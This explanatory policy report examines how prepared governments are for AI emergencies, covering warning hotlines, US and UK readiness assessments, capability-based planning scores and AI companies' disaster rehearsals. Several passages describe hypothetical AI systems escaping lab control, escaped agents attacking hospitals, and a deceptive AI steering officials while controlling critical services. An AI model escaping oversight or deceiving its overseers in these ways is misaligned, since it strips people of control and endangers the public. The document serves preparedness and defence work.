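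The financial crisis did produce new bodies, but mostly by strengthening existing ones. The Financial Stability Board, for example, succeeded an earlier forum. All the major economies faced failing banks at the same time, and experts broadly agreed on how the crisis had spread. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis hurt them too.

WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Experts in companies and government shared information quickly through informal contacts, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. The fix was unusually simple, so the episode is weak evidence that informal contacts would be enough against an AI system that adapts.

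During the pandemic, governments blamed one another, disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. An AI crisis could easily go the same way. In the Guangzhou case, American software harms Chinese patients, so the damage is unequal and the two countries have good reason to argue about fault. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend investigating jointly and rehearsing how to explain a crisis to the public. They also suggest drafting agreements in advance, as diplomats did for phasing down certain refrigerant gases. That text was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

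### Will states admit to their own accidents?

A government may prefer to say nothing about an accident with its best AI system. A warning could reveal what a secret model can do or how weak its safeguards are. Officials may also fear that the government they warn will use the news to justify sanctions or a counterattack.

The Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. Within months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires countries to report civilian nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border, but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States can therefore accept a duty to warn if it leaves out their most closely guarded secrets. But other countries can detect radiation from an accident that a government hides. An AI system that escaped human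 control inside a laboratory might leave no trace abroad until it attacked something, and even then its origin could remain unknown.

Hotlines require less of governments than inspections do. The one that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis only carries messages between their leaders. The two governments used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. They added a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and three years later the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the US election. But a hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

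These cases suggest that an AI channel would work best once an incident had reached the other country. The American government would then have a strong reason to tell China that nobody had ordered the attack on the Guangzhou hospital, because silence might lead to retaliation. It could name the servers involved and say when it expected to shut down the agent, and it would not have to describe the model. A government has much less reason to disclose an accident still confined to a laboratory, although a warning at that stage would leave the most time to prepare.

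Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack could name the same servers and give the same account. A warning would be more credible if it came before any accusation and from people the recipients already knew. Even if the dialogue produced no agreement, it could help by letting the officials who staff the channel meet each other and test the channel before they need it.

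## How ready are governments, according to outside assessments?

Outside assessors find the US government poorly prepared for an AI emergency, and those who have studied Britain want its planning to cover sudden AI incidents. These assessments rely mainly on hypothetical scenarios, published documents and expert discussions. Such evidence can reveal gaps in written plans, but it is less useful for judging how officials would perform in a real crisis.

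### Assessments of the United States

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early assessment of the whole federal government, came out two years before the Hugging Face intrusion. It covers three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign group that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a released model's safeguards to make biological weapons. For each threat, the researchers set out to write a plausible scenario, list how federal agencies could detect and respond to it, and look for gaps.

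In their loss-of-control scenario, an AI company's new model speeds up the company's research about tenfold, compared with two- or threefold for the previous model. Tests suggest that the new model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems. The company still uses the model internally because it fears being overtaken by a less careful competitor. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact in government, or whether anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of runaway AI progress but give it a lower priority than China or misuse.

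Several of the recommendations address this failure. Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview employees of frontier companies regularly, run a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and station auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. They also recommend an AI emergency unit, formal plans with triggers, and regular drills. At the time, the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for emergencies, did not cover AI risks.

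The scenarios depend on disputed assumptions, including that AI could greatly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control an AI agent's goals. Wasil and colleagues argue that any plausible threat should be planned for. A government that rejects both assumptions could dismiss the escape scenario but would still need a plan for a stolen model.

By November 2025, the Trump administration had published its AI Action Plan. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded that the plan was a good start but left gaps in the government's ability to know what AI systems can do, change policy quickly, and respond to incidents.

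Egan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to private ownership of the technology. Private companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, and a handful of them employ most of the experts on advanced AI. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. They therefore want officials to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They also recommend writing policies for possible crises in advance, holding regular exercises with companies, and creating a formal way to learn from incidents.

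The Hugging Face intrusion showed why the last recommendation matters. A public investigator with its own legal powers could have examined the early warning signs that OpenAI mostly left out of the independent review.

Egan and colleagues also wanted CAISI, the federal testing centre, to lead the government's work on AI risks. The White House later gave the coordinating role to the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), whose leaders have more political influence but less technical expertise.

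A forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 reached similar conclusions. About 80 people from government, national security bodies, industry, universities and civil society attended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Panellists said the government lacked the capacity to respond to more autonomous AI, and its efforts were fragmented and mostly focused on existing systems. They were sceptical of a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI. Several preferred a coordination hub that would combine intelligence and planning without directing AI development. The federation suggests the National Counterterrorism Center as a partial model.

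The forum is weaker evidence than a systematic study. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted and helped fund the forum, so the guests may have been more worried than other experts. Participants could speak anonymously, which encourages frankness but means readers can't check what each speaker knew.

Exercises can test decisions more directly. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. They discuss the options in a scenario involving frontier AI and advise the president on how to respond. Such an exercise can show that senior people disagree about what to do, but not whether agencies could carry out their decision.

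### Assessments of Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that studies extreme risks, published a report on AI security incidents in September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report's warning that the risk of a major incident grows as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used. Such incidents include disruption to critical infrastructure and deliberate misuse.

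CLTR saw new legislation as part of the remedy. Longterm Wiki gives the report's subtitle as "Improving emergency preparedness with the UK AI bill and beyond". The British government has still not introduced that bill, so any recommendation that depended on it has not been carried out.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that CLTR's study, RAND's response-plan proposals and Wasil and colleagues' assessment each examine one kind of threat in depth and neglect the rest. This criticism is unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who cover three. But a government that prepared for each threat separately could easily pay for the same response capability several times, or overlook a capability that would help with all of them.

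### Planning without predicting

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed *capability-based planning* for AI, an approach defence planners already use. Officials take a wide range of scenarios and work out what the government would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking risks by likelihood.

The choice of scenarios can bias the result. American emergency planners once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list favoured counterterrorism. To make any such bias visible, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios by rule. They set three yes-or-no questions for each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement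 has occurred.

Three such questions allow eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, they chose the most severe. Four threats could therefore give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

Each response capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The researchers listed 65 of these pairs. A rater judges each pair in each scenario on five points:

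- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable (D):** Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?
- **Effectiveness (E):** How much would it help, from 1 (no real difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
- **Externalities (X):** How much harm would the response itself do, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe)?

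The first three are yes-or-no gates, and the last two are scales. Each scenario also has a severity score (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

A government can then count the scenarios in which a response capability passes a chosen test. The "no-regret" count covers scenarios where the capability applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm (A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2). The "insurance" count covers only catastrophic scenarios where the capability is irreplaceable and helps at least partly (N = yes, E ≥ 2, S ≥ 2). Neither count uses the deployable gate, which shows what the government must prepare beforehand.

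### An example with four scenarios

In this invented example, a government compares three response capabilities.

| Scenario | Severity | Bring departments and companies together within an hour | Shut down rented servers at several cloud companies | Cut power to whole regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to stop one country's payments | 1 | N no, E 2, X 1 | N no, E 2, X 2 | Not applicable |
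| A pathogen designed with AI spreads worldwide | 2 | N yes, E 2, X 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Escaped agents attack hospitals on several continents | 2 | N yes, E 2, X 1 | N yes, E 3, X 2 | N no, E 3, X 3 |
| A deceptive AI system controls critical services | 3 | N no, E 1, X 1 | N yes, E 2, X 3 | N yes, E 3, X 3 |
| **No-regret count** | | **3** | **2** | **0** |
| **Insurance count** | | **2** | **2** | **1** |

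Bringing people together quickly has the highest no-regret count. It fails only in the last scenario, where officials would be taking advice from the system that is deceiving them. Cutting power never qualifies as no-regret because people would die, but it has an insurance count of 1. The insurance rule doesn't count harm from the response, so ministers would have to consider that separately.

The counts also depend on which scenarios are listed. If the government added a second, similar scenario about a deceptive AI system, the insurance count for shutting down servers would rise to 3, while the count for coordination would stay at 2. Shutting down servers would then look like the better insurance, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

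### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of their 65 response capabilities so far. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. This suggests that a government could start with coordination before it decides how much risk to accept. But coordination rarely ends a crisis by itself. When the researchers counted only actions that could change the course of events without severe harm, getting institutions to act together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

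Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and some required 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once. The researchers conclude that the whole response could fail if even one were missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, a government would have all of them ready only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). The researchers' conclusion may be too strong, though, because a government that could shut down only half the copies of a rogue system might still save lives or gain time.

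The pilot has serious weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They wrote the scenarios, selected the response capabilities and gave the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per item. Ratings of anything no government has tried are informed guesses. The method doesn't show when to invest in a response capability. Rating all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 combinations, with up to five judgements for each, so a full version would take many experts a lot of time.

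The ratings are also based on a generally competent government, not any particular one. They show what a government might need, so the figure of 12 out of 13 is not evidence that Britain or the United States lacks 12 response capabilities. Someone would have to audit each country to find out which ones it has.

### Gaps that several assessors name

The table compares the assessors' main complaints with documents published up to December 2026. "Narrower" means that a government has done part of what the assessors asked for.

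| Gap | Who names it | Status | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is clearly in charge | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists; Mengesha and colleagues | Narrower in the US, open in Britain | The SIF coordinates American policy, but neither country has publicly named a lead for loss of control |
| Governments depend on what companies choose to tell them | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists | Narrower in the US and EU, open in Britain | The EU and California require some reports, and New York will from January 2027; the US federal channel for AI control incidents is voluntary |
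| Worried employees lack protection or a contact | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Somani and colleagues | Narrower | California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks; no equivalent federal law is known |
| Governments lack technical expertise | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists | Narrower | American and British institutes test unreleased models, but have published no measurement of how far AI speeds up AI research |
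| There are no response plans for particular AI scenarios | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists | Narrower | US agencies have published advice for AI developers, but no known public plan for their own response to loss of control |
| There is no agreed trigger for an emergency response | Wasil and colleagues; Somani and colleagues | Open | US agencies have left a common severity score for future work |
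| Officials hold too few exercises | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists | Open | CISA ran two exercises on cyber incidents in 2024; no national exercise on loss of control is publicly known |
| Governments have no reliable way to warn each other | Wasil and colleagues; Wilkinson and colleagues | Narrower | The United States and China agreed to create a channel, but have not said which incidents it covers |

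None of the gaps has been closed. Most of the progress has been in getting information to governments, and there has been much less on what they would do with it. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, still lists a call for American "playbooks" among its publications on AI incidents (The Future Society).

The entry on exercises relies on limited public information. CISA held its first exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not reveal which incident the participants simulated, and that withholding this is normal practice. Officials could therefore have rehearsed more than outsiders know.

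Congress could close some of the gaps. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) lists bills under consideration in September, including the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Lawmakers had not agreed on how far regulation should go.

### Could secret or general plans fill the gaps?

Governments may have classified plans that name a leader, set triggers and record the results of exercises, so some of these gaps may exist only in the public record.

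Secret plans can't fill every gap, though, because some measures only work if people outside government know about them. A cloud company has to know whose shutdown order it must obey, a worried employee needs to know which number to call, and companies must know their reporting duties. The scenarios could often be public too. Mengesha and colleagues note that theirs contain no intelligence, so allies could exchange them without revealing secrets.

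General emergency plans could also provide some of the preparation needed for AI emergencies. The British government assumes this when it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a team that has rehearsed for a pandemic will be better prepared for a pathogen designed with AI.

The pilot gives this approach some support. Mengesha and colleagues compared what each scenario required with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological attacks, but 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. General plans therefore seem to address much of the criticism about misuse but much less of the criticism about loss of control.

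Concentration of power is a particular problem because stronger emergency arrangements might help a faction within the government use AI to seize control.

### Is a take-off too speculative to plan for?

Participants at the Capitol forum discussed the view that AGI is too distant or too poorly defined to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. A briefing paper for the event also described the idea that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, that takes a long time to spread through society. If that is right, officials could waste years planning for a sudden take-off and neglect ordinary cyberattacks.

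Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are unreliable. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the same article, Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, says the danger is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the experts gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk, and a chance of over 20% without those efforts. A 12% chance would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in Britain's National Risk Register, the same as a pandemic.

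Hinton's objection applies to these estimates too. The survey also defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a very bad cyberattack could cause that much damage without any take-off. The result supports planning for severe AI incidents but does not show that a take-off is likely.

This objection is therefore strongest against detailed take-off plans and precise triggers for events nobody has seen. It is a weak reason not to name a lead department, hold exercises or keep a list of contacts. The incidents of 2026 happened without a take-off and would have justified all three.

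### Could planning do harm?

Heavy preparation could slow useful technology. If every new model had to wait for a government test, patients might wait longer for a medical tool and small companies might give up. Governments could also misuse emergency powers, which is why the Cato Institute wants strict limits on them. A new emergency unit might exaggerate threats to protect its budget.

These concerns apply mainly to compulsory testing, auditors inside companies and broad shutdown powers. They barely apply to an exercise or an agreed contact list, because neither gives officials power over a company. A coordination hub falls in between, because it could prevent confusion in a crisis but might also gain powers its founders never intended.

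Egan and colleagues share the concern about regulation and warn against policies "built solely on speculative fears". But they argue that poor preparation could also hold AI back. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades, and an AI disaster could cause a similar backlash. A government that handled an incident competently would be under less pressure to ban the technology.

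### What AI companies are rehearsing

AI companies are already preparing for that backlash. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately rehearsing what might follow a catastrophic AI event. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the story. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Either a swarm of agents that escapes from a test or a person who misuses an available model could cause it.

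Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months (between April and October 2027). Axios didn't name them, so readers can't judge their expertise or motives. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Some security specialists doubt the most extreme warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

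The companies' reported planning concentrates on public anger and on educating members of Congress, whereas the assessors want governments to prepare to restore water supplies and find escaped AI agents. The companies may also rehearse technical responses, since OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of situations. But they have a commercial interest in what happens after a disaster, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would then propose.

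Those laws could include a pause in AI development, a ban on superintelligence or a compulsory kill switch. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would struggle, partly because the economy depends on AI investment and partly because anyone can download open-weight models. If Congress had no proposals of its own ready, it might have to rely on the companies' proposals during the crisis. Preparing policies in advance, as Egan and colleagues advise, would reduce that dependence.

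A company's own exercise may also miss attacks that involve several developers. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell the data. Anthropic could have blocked that request without knowing how the hacker got the data, and DeepSeek could have missed the attempted sale. Investigators would have needed evidence from both companies and the banks, in at least three countries.
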